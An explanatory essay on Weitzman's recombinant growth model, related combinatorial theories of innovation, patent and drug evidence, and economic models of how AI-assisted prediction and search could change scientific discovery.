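# Weitzman's recombinant growth and AI-accelerated discovery

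## What is recombinant growth, and why does processing capacity limit it?

Recombinant growth is economic growth that comes from combining existing ideas into new ones. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) traces the notion to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1934 defined innovation as "new combinations" of existing resources. The American economist Martin Weitzman gave it a mathematical form in 1998. In his account, the possible combinations multiply so fast that an economy eventually has far more of them than it can try. Growth then depends on processing capacity, the resources available to select and test possible ideas and develop them into usable ones.

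### The question behind the model

Theories that explain growth by ideas need a rule for how fast ideas arrive. This rule is the idea production function: a formula giving the rate of new ideas from the stock of existing ideas and the resources put into research. The economist Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes a simple version as

new ideas per year = ν · R · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers, ν is a constant that sets how productive they are, and φ measures how much old ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. A positive φ means past discoveries make today's researchers more productive. A negative φ means new ideas get harder to find because researchers have already found the easiest ones. Jones compares this to fishing in a small pond, where each catch makes the next fish harder to catch.

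Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the stock, ν·R / A^(1−φ). Paul Romer's 1990 model in effect sets φ to 1, so A drops out of the growth rate and a fixed number of researchers keeps the stock growing at a constant rate indefinitely. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock grows, and only a growing number of researchers can sustain it. When that number grows at a rate n, the growth rate of the stock settles at n/(1−φ). With φ at one half and 1% more researchers each year, the stock eventually grows by 2% a year. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Long-run growth depends on how fast research inputs grow, because each further advance takes more research.

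A great deal therefore depends on φ, and the formula gives no reason why old ideas should enter in this way. Tsur and Zemel (2006) remark in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* that the earlier literature mostly got steady long-run growth by restricting how knowledge accumulates. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) wanted to derive the function from an account of how people come up with ideas.

Weitzman's example was an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plant varieties to get better ones and can then use successful crosses as parents. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the economist Matt Clancy retells Weitzman's other example, Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before he found one that worked. Inventors could then use the bulb as a component in desk lamps, spotlights and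 headlights. In both examples, new ideas come from combining old ones, and somebody has to pay for many failed attempts.

### Counting and testing combinations

A candidate combination is a possible new idea that nobody has yet developed or tested (Weitzman's term is "seed idea"). In the simplest version of the model, each candidate joins two existing ideas. A stock of A ideas contains A(A−1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many ideas means roughly a hundred times as many pairs. This disproportionate growth in possible combinations is called the combinatorial explosion, and it is even faster when candidates can join more than two ideas. Jones illustrates the scale with twenty objects, which can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders. Someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them.

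That sum doesn't show how many of the combinations are useful. Jones repeats a question about such calculations attributed to the economist George Akerlof: "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" Weitzman addresses this by giving each candidate a probability of success that depends on spending.

In Tsur and Zemel's restatement the mechanism works as follows. Let H be the number of pairs that were not available before, that is, all the pairs in the present stock minus all the pairs in the previous period's stock. The economy spends a share s of its output Y on research, which comes to sY/H for each new pair. Each pair turns into a usable idea with probability π (here a function, not the number 3.14). With no spending π is zero. It rises with spending, typically by less and less for each extra dollar, and it cannot exceed 1. Multiplying the number of pairs by the chance of success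 gives

new ideas = H · π(sY/H)

A made-up success curve illustrates this. Let π(x) = x/(1+x), with x in millions of dollars per pair, and let the research budget be $100 million. A hundred new pairs then yield 50 ideas, a thousand yield 91, and ten thousand yield 99. No number of pairs yields more than 100, because the budget is now the limit. With plenty of money and few pairs, the number of pairs is the limit, since a hundred pairs can never yield more than a hundred ideas.

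The general argument takes two lines. Write x for spending per pair, sY/H. Then H·π(x) equals sY·π(x)/x, and as H grows without limit x shrinks towards zero and π(x)/x tends to π'(0), the slope of the success curve at zero. So

new ideas → π'(0) · sY

and H has dropped out. The quantity π'(0) is the number of usable ideas that a dollar of research buys when candidates are abundant, and 1/π'(0) is the cost of one usable idea. Tsur and Zemel show that this unit cost never rises as the stock of ideas grows, and that it settles at 1/π'(0) as a floor.

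Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, explicitly states the assumption behind this argument, that π'(0) is finite. If the first cent spent on a pair had an unboundedly large effect on its chances, an economy could keep gaining by spreading a fixed budget over more and more pairs, and the supply of pairs would always matter. A finite slope seems the safer assumption for filaments or plant crosses, since a trial can barely be carried out with almost no money.

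### A worked example

Clancy's example starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are viable and that each test costs $1 million. If an economy the size of the United States in 2020 spent its entire $21 trillion output on tests, it could test 21 million pairs a year. The table shows how the stock of ideas grows if researchers test every new pair at each step.

| Step | Stock of ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all | Share of a $21 trillion output |
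|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion | 0.03% |
| 2 | 210 | 10,919 | $11 billion | 0.05% |
| 3 | 319 | 28,776 | $29 billion | 0.14% |
| 4 | 607 | 133,200 | $133 billion | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,939 | about 1.7 million | $1.7 trillion | 8% |
| 6 | about 18,900 | about 177 million | $177 trillion | 840% |

(Clancy rounds differently and puts the last two counts of pairs at 1.6 million and 153 million.)

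The stock grows by 49%, 41% and 52% in the first three steps, which could pass for ordinary exponential growth. It then grows by 90%, 219% and 874% in the next three. Once the stock is large, each step roughly squares it and divides by 200, so the number of digits nearly doubles. Testing everything takes 8% of output at step 5 but would take more than eight times the whole of output at step 6, so the economy can no longer pay for it.

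The size of the research budget has little effect on when processing capacity becomes the limit. An economy that spends 3% of its output on research can pay for 630,000 tests, which covers step 4 but not step 5. Raising the share to 100% would delay the limit by one step. Cutting the price of a test to a hundredth as well would delay it by one more. The whole of output would then pay for 2.1 billion tests, enough for the 177 million pairs at step 6 but not the about 1.6 trillion at step 7.

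Clancy reports that Weitzman noticed that a long slow stretch followed by a sudden acceleration looks rather like the history of innovation. Income per person over the past two thousand years has the same shape. This is weak evidence, because many other mechanisms produce a curve that bends upwards. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* describes the empirical support for the recombination view as limited and often inconclusive. The processing limit does at least explain why growth in income per person has held fairly steady for the past century, which the explosion alone cannot.

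### The long-run growth rate

Once the research budget becomes the limiting factor, the economy grows at a constant rate. Each usable idea adds to income, a fixed share of that income goes back into research, and each dollar of research buys a fixed number of further ideas. Clancy compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal leaves a fixed number of offspring.

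To derive the formula from this, let output be F(K, A·L), where K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is the size of the workforce, and A makes each worker more productive. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both K and A·L doubles output. Suppose that output, capital and ideas all grow at the same rate g, and that capital does not wear out.

- Capital grows by g·K a year, and this must equal s_k·Y, where s_k is the share of output invested in capital. So K = s_k·Y/g.
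- Ideas grow by g·A a year, and this must equal π'(0)·s·Y. So A = s·π'(0)·Y/g.

Putting both into F and taking out the common factor Y/g gives Y = (Y/g)·F(s_k, s·π'(0)·L), and therefore

g = F(s_k, s·π'(0)·L)

which Tsur and Zemel identify as Weitzman's general result. The growth rate depends on how much the economy invests in capital, how much it spends on research, how many ideas a dollar of research buys, and how many people work. The number of possible combinations appears nowhere in it. Nor does it matter whether people combine ideas two, three or ten at a time, as long as π'(0) stays the same.

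Cheaper tests barely delay the moment when the budget binds, but they raise π'(0), which in the formula permanently raises the growth rate. The size of the increase depends on F. If F takes a common textbook form in which capital earns a third of income, doubling π'(0) multiplies the growth rate by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, so 2% a year becomes 3.2%.

### When the research share is a choice

Weitzman treated the two shares, s and s_k, as fixed. Tsur and Zemel instead have a planner choose them to make people as well off as possible over time, and they find that some economies then stop growing.

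Research and investment in capital compete for the same income. A country with little capital gains more from another machine than from another idea, so at first it does no research and builds up capital. Whether it ever switches to research depends on two conditions. First, its long-run return on capital has to exceed the rate at which its people discount the future. This return depends among other things on π'(0) and L, so a country that is too inefficient at turning research money into ideas will not meet the condition. Second, it has to start with capital above a threshold that varies with its initial stock of ideas. An economy below the threshold never finds sustained research worth paying for, and it ends with a fixed stock of ideas and no growth. Tsur and Zemel conclude that capital from abroad can start growth in a country that is merely poor, but a country that fails the first condition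 has to change its structure, for example by reducing corruption or enforcing property rights.

Economies that do grow end up spending constant shares of income on research and on capital, so Weitzman's assumption of fixed shares is defensible, but only in the long run. With a return on capital of 6%, a discount rate of 2%, a moderate preference for smooth consumption and capital earning a third of income, Tsur and Zemel's formulas give growth of 2% a year and a research share of 22%. That share is several times what any country reports spending on research and development. Either "research" in the model covers much more than laboratory work, or the model's magnitudes should not be taken literally.

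In both versions a single authority pays for all the research. In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth through Market Production of Knowledge and Intellectual Property Rights*, Marchese, Marsiglio and colleagues (2014) instead have private firms do the research, and the government buys their patented ideas and releases them for free. In the long run the economy grows just as fast. Before then, price distortions and the legal costs of protecting patents use up some of the resources, which can prevent a country that starts with too little from ever reaching sustained growth.

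### If the cost of combining changes

Steady growth also requires the cost of a usable idea to stay constant as ideas accumulate. Weitzman examined what happens when that cost changes, and Clancy summarizes three possible outcomes. Growth can halt if ideas become harder to combine and the economy relies on them heavily enough. It stays steady and exponential if the cost stabilizes. It can become infinite if ideas keep getting easier to combine.

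The reason is easy to see if output simply rises in step with the stock of ideas. When the stock doubles, the research budget doubles too. At a constant cost per idea it buys twice as many new ideas, and the growth rate stays where it was. If the cost has meanwhile gone up, the budget buys less than twice as many, and the growth rate falls with every doubling, towards zero. If the cost has gone down, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Say the first takes 35 years and each later one 10% less: the times then add up to only 350 years, however many doublings there are, so the stock would become infinite by that date. (No real economy could do this. The sum shows where the assumption breaks down.)

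The theory doesn't determine which case applies, and Clancy gives a reason for each direction. Ideas built from many layers of older ideas may be harder to combine, while new tools, including artificial intelligence, may make viable combinations easier to find. Other combinatorial theories, such as the economist Brian Arthur's and the one in Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), make different assumptions about the value of a combination.

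### The size of the workforce

The L term in the growth formula is more awkward. A larger workforce permanently raises the growth rate, and a workforce that keeps growing makes the growth rate keep rising. The steady case leads back to Romer's φ of 1, because once the cost of an idea is constant, new ideas are proportional to the research budget, the budget is proportional to output, and output on the steady path is proportional to A. Weitzman derived the idea production function from combinations, as he had set out to do, but in the long run it reduces to the version that the data had already cast doubt on.

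Jones (1995) had reported this problem three years earlier in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many models of the time predicted that growth should rise with the scale of the economy or of its research effort, but he found this inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries. According to his later survey, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while American income per person stayed close to the trend of about 1.8% a year that it had followed since 1870. If growth were proportional to research effort, it should also have risen about eightfold.

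Tsur and Zemel hold L constant and Privileggi sets it equal to one, which simplifies the algebra but doesn't answer the objection. Jones's remedy is a φ below 1, which in Weitzman's terms is the case where usable ideas take more resources to produce as they accumulate. Growth then fades away unless the workforce grows. If the workforce grows at rate n, growth continues at n/(1−φ), and a larger research share raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. On this reading, processing capacity is an even tighter limit than in Weitzman's steady case, because it has to keep expanding just to maintain the growth rate.

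Jones acknowledges that the evidence does not strictly rule out a φ of 0.95, which would be hard to distinguish from 1 over any ordinary period. But in the simplest form of his formula, if the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, ideas would grow by 20% a year in the long run with a φ of 0.95. With a φ of about 0.5, they would grow by near 2% a year.

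## Do other combinatorial theories put the limit in the same place?

In Weitzman's model, the combinatorial explosion ends when the research budget can no longer cover every candidate combination. Several later theories share his view of invention as recombination but disagree about what stops the explosion. The web page *Combinatorial innovation* quotes a popular version of the recombination view from the technology writers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who say that even if technology stopped advancing now, nobody could ever exhaust the ways of configuring today's applications, machines, tasks and distribution channels. Their claim leaves open which combinations people try and what it costs to try them.

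### Brian Arthur's stepping stones

The economist Brian Arthur set out his theory in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). As he explains in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), people combine existing building blocks into new ones and occasionally use a technology to capture a newly discovered phenomenon, which adds another building block. (The light bulb, for instance, uses the glow of a heated wire.) Needs then influence which of the results survive.

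Arthur and Polak (2004) give radio as an example in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. In 1912 engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and the two helped make possible a device that shifts a signal's frequency. Transmitters, receivers and finally broadcasting followed.

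To study this process, they built a small artificial world, described in a paper whose journal version dates from 2006. Its technologies are logic circuits, which turn true-or-false inputs into true-or-false outputs, so a computer can check exactly what each one does. A run usually starts with a single part, the NAND gate, whose output is false only when both its inputs are true. At each step, the program wires together between two and twelve parts at random and compares the result with a fixed list of needs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they are equal. It keeps a circuit that comes closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or that does the same job more efficiently. The new circuit replaces any circuit it improves on and becomes a part for later steps.

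Within 250,000 steps, some runs had produced a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers (numbers with four binary digits). With a shorter list of needs, chosen to lead up to addition, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 functions have the same number of inputs (16) and outputs (9) as an 8-bit adder, so picking functions at random would have had almost no chance of finding it.

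Arthur and Polak then took one item off the shorter list: the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. After a million steps the program had not found even a 2-bit adder. Counting the possible functions shows why. A full adder has three inputs and two outputs, a format with 65,536 possible functions, so random wiring has a fair chance of hitting it. A 2-bit adder has four inputs and three outputs, and about 281 trillion functions fit that format. (These are rough odds, because random wiring doesn't produce all functions equally often.)

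Having a full adder on the list of needs matters even before the program builds one. In some runs the program built the 2-bit adder first, because it had kept circuits that were partway to a full adder and could use them as parts. It would not have kept those circuits if the full adder had not been on the list.

This differs from Weitzman's long-run formula, in which a dollar spent on abundant candidates always buys the same number of ideas, so total spending determines how many ideas are found. In the circuit experiment, a million steps without the stepping stone achieved less than 64,000 steps did with it. Processing capacity still limits the search, since every step takes computer time, but what a test yields depends on what people have already built and had a use for. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from the book, Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without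 radio and the need for radio communication. Progress in the experiment also came in bursts. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders fairly soon afterwards.

How far this carries over to an economy is uncertain, because Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves. A long and varied list slowed the search for any particular complex circuit, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder. When they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the method did worse. The method works best where complex goals repeat simpler patterns, as adders do. In a real economy, nobody writes the list in advance, and needs can change as technologies do. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, base their model on this interaction, in which a society's resources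 come from its technologies together with its needs, problems and goals.

### Tinkering without a research budget

The biologist Stuart Kauffman is known for the idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things that can come next, given what already exists. He is one of four researchers who applied this kind of reasoning to the Industrial Revolution. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, let M be the number of kinds of goods in the economy. In each period

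new goods = P · (α₁ · M + α₂ · pairs + α₃ · triples + α₄ · sets of four)

where pairs, triples and sets of four are counted among the M goods. P·α₁ is the chance that modifying a single good gives a new one worth having, P·α₂ is the chance for any given pair, and so on. The chances fall as the sets get larger: in their calibration a set of four has one sixteenth the chance of a single good. Nobody plans or pays for research. People tinker with what is around them, and the chances stay the same for the whole of history.

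Few new goods appear for a long time, because few goods make few combinations. Eventually there are so many combinations that even a tiny chance of success produces very many new goods. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) calculate the wait for a version that allows sets of any size. Starting from two objects, with a 1% chance of success for every combination, the count passes ten billion after 85 steps. With a 0.01% chance, it takes 7,800 steps. Making success a hundred times rarer therefore makes the wait about ninety times longer but doesn't prevent the take-off.

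Koppl and colleagues conclude that an industrial revolution was certain to happen somewhere, and that its arrival in eighteenth-century England was largely an accident. In this theory, rulers who seize inventions lower P, but that only delays the take-off.

Nothing in the model stops the explosion once it has started, and letting old objects disappear hardly helps. In the 1% example, Cortês and colleagues calculate that everything eventually dies out if more than 0.5% of objects vanish at each step. At 0.4999% the explosion still comes, after 686 steps instead of 85. They leave for future work a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test. That would be Weitzman's limit, and the model needs a limit of some kind to fit the steady growth of the past century.

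The evidence for the take-off is thin too. Koppl and colleagues fit their model to total world output from AD 1 to 2015, and the simulated curve has the right shape. But they take population from historical estimates instead of deriving it, and population rose more than fortyfold over that period, so part of the upward bend comes from the population data. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) acknowledge in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that population growth is one simple explanation for the curve's shape.

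Koppl and colleagues are wary of extrapolating it. They recall a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors, who calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth rates began to fall within about a decade, well before reaching the level the forecast implied.

### Charles Jones's recipes

The models so far mostly count ideas. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy calls this an odd way to value the light bulb, which mattered because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones therefore gives each idea a quality. He also wanted combinations to affect the growth rate, and he calls it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that they drop out of the growth rate in Weitzman's model.

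In Jones's model, ideas are recipes. A recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Each has a productivity drawn at random from a probability distribution, and for each purpose the economy uses only the best recipe researchers have evaluated. Growth therefore depends on how fast the best of 2^N draws improves.

The exponential distribution makes this easy to work out. If the average draw is 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). Among K draws, the best will be near the value that only one draw in K exceeds, so K·e^(−x) = 1 and x = ln K. The exact average is slightly higher, about ln K + 0.58. With K = 2^N this becomes

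average best recipe ≈ N · ln 2 + 0.58

| Ingredients | Recipes | Average best | Chance that a further recipe beats that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 | about 1 in 1.9 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28.3 | about 1 in 2 trillion |

Going from 10 to 20 ingredients gives researchers about a thousand times as many recipes, and the best one becomes about a thousand times harder to beat. The two effects offset each other, so the best recipe improves roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of recipes had only doubled, the best would have risen by 0.69.

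So the rarity of better recipes restrains the explosion here. It also means that each extra ingredient adds the same 0.69 to the best recipe, a smaller percentage every time, so the number of ingredients has to grow exponentially to keep productivity growing at a steady rate. Jones gets this exponential growth from a growing number of researchers, using the idea production function for ingredients instead of ideas. With the earlier figures, a φ of one half and 1% more researchers a year, this semi-endogenous growth again settles at 2% a year for both ingredients and income per person.

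The result depends on the shape of the distribution. With the bell-shaped normal distribution, very good recipes are rarer and growth is half as fast, 1% in the same example. If the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed, very good recipes are common enough for the growth rate to rise without bound. With the Gompertz distribution, very good recipes are so rare that productivity rises only by constant amounts and the growth rate falls towards zero.

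Nobody can observe the distribution of all possible recipes, so Jones uses patent data. His model implies that the yearly number of improvements should keep growing, whereas an earlier model by Samuel Kortum implies that it should stay constant. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, and 186,000 of the roughly 390,000 granted in 2019. The increase favours Jones's model, although he cautions that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent.

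### Is it free to evaluate a recipe?

Researchers in Jones's model spend their time on ingredients, and the resulting recipes take no further research. The 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes and the 41st about a trillion, yet with a φ of zero both ingredients take the same amount of research. Clancy objects in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that growth would slow if evaluating each recipe took resources. Research resources can grow exponentially at best, and the number of recipes to evaluate grows faster.

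The slowdown would be severe. At $1 million per test, as in Clancy's earlier example, the entire 2020 output of the United States would pay for testing every recipe from 24 ingredients but not from 25. If the best recipe stands at 14.4 and the number of evaluated recipes doubles every 35 years, the best gains 0.69 over the next 35 years. That is about 0.13% a year, and the percentage keeps falling.

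Jones replies that perhaps only the good ideas take time. Researchers can immediately discard an idea like chicken ice cream, and chess grandmasters often find the best move even though the number of possible lines of play grows explosively. If only improvements on the current best idea need serious work, the load is manageable, because each new ingredient yields about 0.69 such improvements on average, however many ingredients there already are. Clancy describes this as a two-stage process in which researchers sort through the possibilities effortlessly and then work on developing the promising ones.

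Sorting doesn't have to be complete for this to work. If researchers could screen only one recipe in a million, picked at random, the best one they found would be lower by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, but this loss would occur only once and the long-run growth rate would stay the same. Jones's result depends on the fraction they can screen not shrinking too fast as each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. The chess example doesn't establish that, because the board and pieces are always the same. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume in their model of AI-aided research that the ability to sort weakens as the number of possibilities grows.

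Jones notes that research teams have been growing, perhaps because it takes more people to evaluate the best recipes. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) similarly argues that a larger space of possible technologies is harder to search, which lowers the productivity of research and makes teams of specialists more valuable. If that is right, the limit in Jones's model is processing capacity after all, specifically people's ability to screen recipes.

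### Evidence from patents and drugs

All these theories assume that invention is mostly recombination. This can be tested with patents, because the US Patent Office tags each one with codes for the technologies it uses. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Hyejin Youn and colleagues examined patent records back to 1790 and found that about 40% of patents refine an existing combination of codes. INET Oxford, an economics institute, puts the share of new combinations at 60% and adds that new building blocks have been arriving more slowly. Jones cites a separate study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, in which the share of patents with a novel combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

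The findings in Clancy's *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (2018) are less encouraging. He finds that the connections patents make between technologies have become less and less novel since the 1950s, and that the number of fields to which those connections apply stopped growing in the 1980s. He then estimates an idea production function in which researchers learn from earlier successes which components work well together. The estimates are consistent with a field getting "fished out" unless someone keeps discovering new connections. The number of further patent applications that each patent leads to has trended downwards since the 1940s.

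This is compatible with the rising share of novel combinations, because a patent can be the first to combine three technologies even if every pair of them has appeared together before. It is evidence against treating the cost of an idea as constant, and it fits Arthur's view that what people can invent next depends on which connections they have already found.

Patent codes are administrative labels, but drugs allow a more direct measurement. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studied 13,786 anti-allergic drugs developed by 310 firms. Most were patented molecules, not approved medicines. An algorithm broke each molecule into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves in the body, and found 1,044 different ones. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. It counts as a recombination if all its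 groups were known but the firm had never put them together in one drug.

Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel. The rest reused a combination that the firm already had. The share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82% over the period, while the novel share fell from 20% to 8%. If a combination has to be new to the whole market and not just to the firm, the overall share of recombinations drops from 79% to 65%.

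The number of new drugs stayed at roughly 650 a year even as the stock of known groups grew. A typical drug contains about five groups, and 1,044 groups can form about ten trillion sets of five. Most of those sets are surely useless or chemically impossible, but a shortage of combinations evidently did not limit the number of drugs. A processing limit of Weitzman's kind would produce this pattern. Steady demand for allergy medicine would too, and the drug counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

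New building blocks still matter. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a novel group got a larger stock-market response and more patent citations than recombinations did. Teng also built a growth model and fitted it to the data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. The fall to zero is partly due to the model's assumption that a newly found group is increasingly likely to be one that another firm already knows.

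## How could AI change the search for useful combinations?

Artificial intelligence can help with recombination by finding existing knowledge that a researcher would otherwise have missed and by predicting which combinations are most likely to work. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) model these effects separately in an idea production function. They find that wider access to knowledge raises long-run growth in the model, while better prediction raises growth only temporarily.

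### Access to knowledge and the ability to search

In a world with A ideas, each researcher can draw on A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000. The share a researcher can use falls from 10% to 1% as knowledge grows, which economists call the burden of knowledge.

A combination can include or leave out each accessible idea, as with Jones's ingredients, so A^φ ideas make 2^(A^φ) combinations. Most of these are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. The number of new ideas that one researcher discovers in a given period is

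discoveries per researcher = β · [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1] / θ

Here β is a general discovery rate, so doubling it doubles the number of discoveries. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the ability to search. When there are many combinations, 1% more of them yields about θ% more discoveries. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches β · ln 2 · A^φ, and discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of accessible ideas.

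| Ability to search (θ) | Discoveries with 10 accessible ideas (1,024 combinations) | Discoveries with 20 accessible ideas (about 1 million combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9β | 13.9β |
| 0.1 | 10β | 30β |
| 0.5 | 62β | 2,046β |

If φ is 0.5, a researcher can access 10 ideas when the world has 100, and 20 when it has 400. Two researchers who each know 10 ideas, with no overlap, also have 20 as a team. If θ is 0.5, they would make 124β discoveries separately and 2,046β together, but if θ is zero, they would make 13.9β either way. Search tools that raise θ are therefore more useful to teams that pool their knowledge.

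Agrawal and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Kauffman, interpret θ = 0 as the case where a researcher starts from a combination that already works and changes one idea at a time. With 10 accessible ideas there are 10 such changes to try, and with 20 there are 20. A higher θ means the researcher can search a larger part of the space, further from what already works.

Different AI tools affect different parts of the formula. BenchSci, which searches millions of papers for substances that have worked in experiments, should raise φ. Atomwise, which predicts which molecules could become drugs, should raise θ.

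### What lasts and what fades

To get the total for the economy, Agrawal and colleagues multiply by L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated research. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41% more discoveries.

They then assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows, because the combinatorial explosion eventually overwhelms any search technology. This brings the model back to Jones's semi-endogenous growth, with a long-run rate of

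growth = λn / (1 − φ)

where n is population growth. It also gives φ a clearer meaning. In Jones's function φ simply measured how much old ideas help or hinder research, whereas here it measures how much of the existing knowledge a researcher can reach.

With n at 1%, λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, growth is 2% a year, as in the earlier examples. AI that widened access enough to raise φ to 0.6 would permanently increase growth to 2.5%. Neither β nor θ appears in the formula, so AI that improves them has no effect on long-run growth.

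Growth can take more than a century to return to its long-run rate, though. Suppose AI doubles β in this economy when θ is already close to zero and the share of people doing research stays the same. The stock of ideas then starts to grow by 4% a year instead of 2%. Growth is still about 2.9% after fifty years and 2.5% after a hundred, so few people living through this could tell it from a permanent increase. The stock eventually becomes four times as large as it would have been without AI.

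Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls rather than deriving it, partly because a θ that stayed above zero would eventually make the growth rate rise without bound. Better AI raises θ while the growing number of combinations lowers it, and they assume that the second effect always outweighs the first eventually.

### Testing the best candidates first

The cost of testing limits growth in Weitzman's model, but the 2018 formula doesn't include it explicitly. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) restores this cost. It also replaces the growing stock of ideas with a fixed set of possible designs, such as all the molecules that chemists could build from certain parts, because most scientists using AI at the time were searching sets of this kind.

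In prioritised search, a predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success, and an innovator tests the candidates in order, starting with the most likely to work. The innovator stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's probability of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of the test. This approach adapts a 1979 paper in which Weitzman worked out the best order for opening boxes with unknown contents.

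Suppose one of 1,000 candidates works. Finding it by testing in random order takes about 500 tests on average. If a model ranks it somewhere in its top 50, the average falls to about 26. At $1 million per test, as in Clancy's example, the expected cost falls from $500 million to $26 million, so in Weitzman's terms each dollar of research yields more usable ideas.

Better prediction can either increase or reduce the demand for tests. Suppose a success is worth $100 million and a random search costs $500 million on average. Nobody would run any tests without the model, but with it the search is worth doing and takes about 26 tests on average. If a still better model places the success in its top 5, the average falls to 3. Agrawal and colleagues show that, in general, a better model can raise or lower the maximum number of tests worth running, because it makes some candidates worth testing and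 rules out others.

Cheaper searches make more projects worth starting, so AI could increase total demand for processing capacity even as it reduces the number of tests per discovery. Agrawal and colleagues describe prediction and testing as complements, meaning that improving either raises the return on investing in the other. They warn that much of the potential gain from AI may not materialise unless somebody pays for more testing capacity.

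The speed of testing matters as well as the price. If each test takes a year, working through the top 50 one by one takes about 26 years on average. Testing all 50 at once takes one year but costs $50 million instead of $26 million. The slower the tests, the stronger the case for running them in parallel. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a field can get stuck with slow, parallel testing because switching requires investment and reorganisation. Some governments are paying for "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system chooses a candidate, a robot tests it, and the result improves the next prediction. In such a laboratory, an unlikely candidate can be worth testing if the result would improve predictions in a part of the space where the system has little data.

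### Where checking is cheap and where it is expensive

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026, *AI in Science*) model research productivity as the product of four factors: how well scientists pose questions, generate ideas, design candidates and test them. A low value for any factor reduces the product, but it is not a strict bottleneck, because a tenfold improvement in design multiplies output by ten even if testing never improves. In practice such gains can run out, and how soon depends on the field.

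In mathematics, testing a candidate can require very few resources. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the previous ones. It needs no laboratory or referee, so AI can try many candidate proofs and discard the failures automatically.

In biology, somebody has to make the molecule and measure what it does. Suppose one in ten proteins designed by an AI system binds to its target. Finding one that binds then takes ten tests on average. Perfect prediction would reduce this to one, so better designs could yield at most ten times as many successes from the same number of tests. Any further increase would have to come from more testing. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and the later steps take longer.

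People are still needed even when checking is easy. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but somebody still has to judge whether it matters and explain it to others. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of programs that look for cases that contradict an existing theory. Such a program may produce a long list, and a scientist may still have to pick out the few cases worth exploring.

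AI could also make this judging harder. Jones suggested that researchers can discard bad ideas with almost no effort, but it would take more effort if AI turned bad ideas into finished papers that looked much like good ones.

### What happened after AlphaFold2

There is still little direct evidence on how AI changes laboratory research. In a widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had led scientists at a large company to discover 44% more materials. But MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

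AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, offers better evidence. The shape reveals how the protein works and how drugs might act on it, but determining one in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines how this changed researchers' work.

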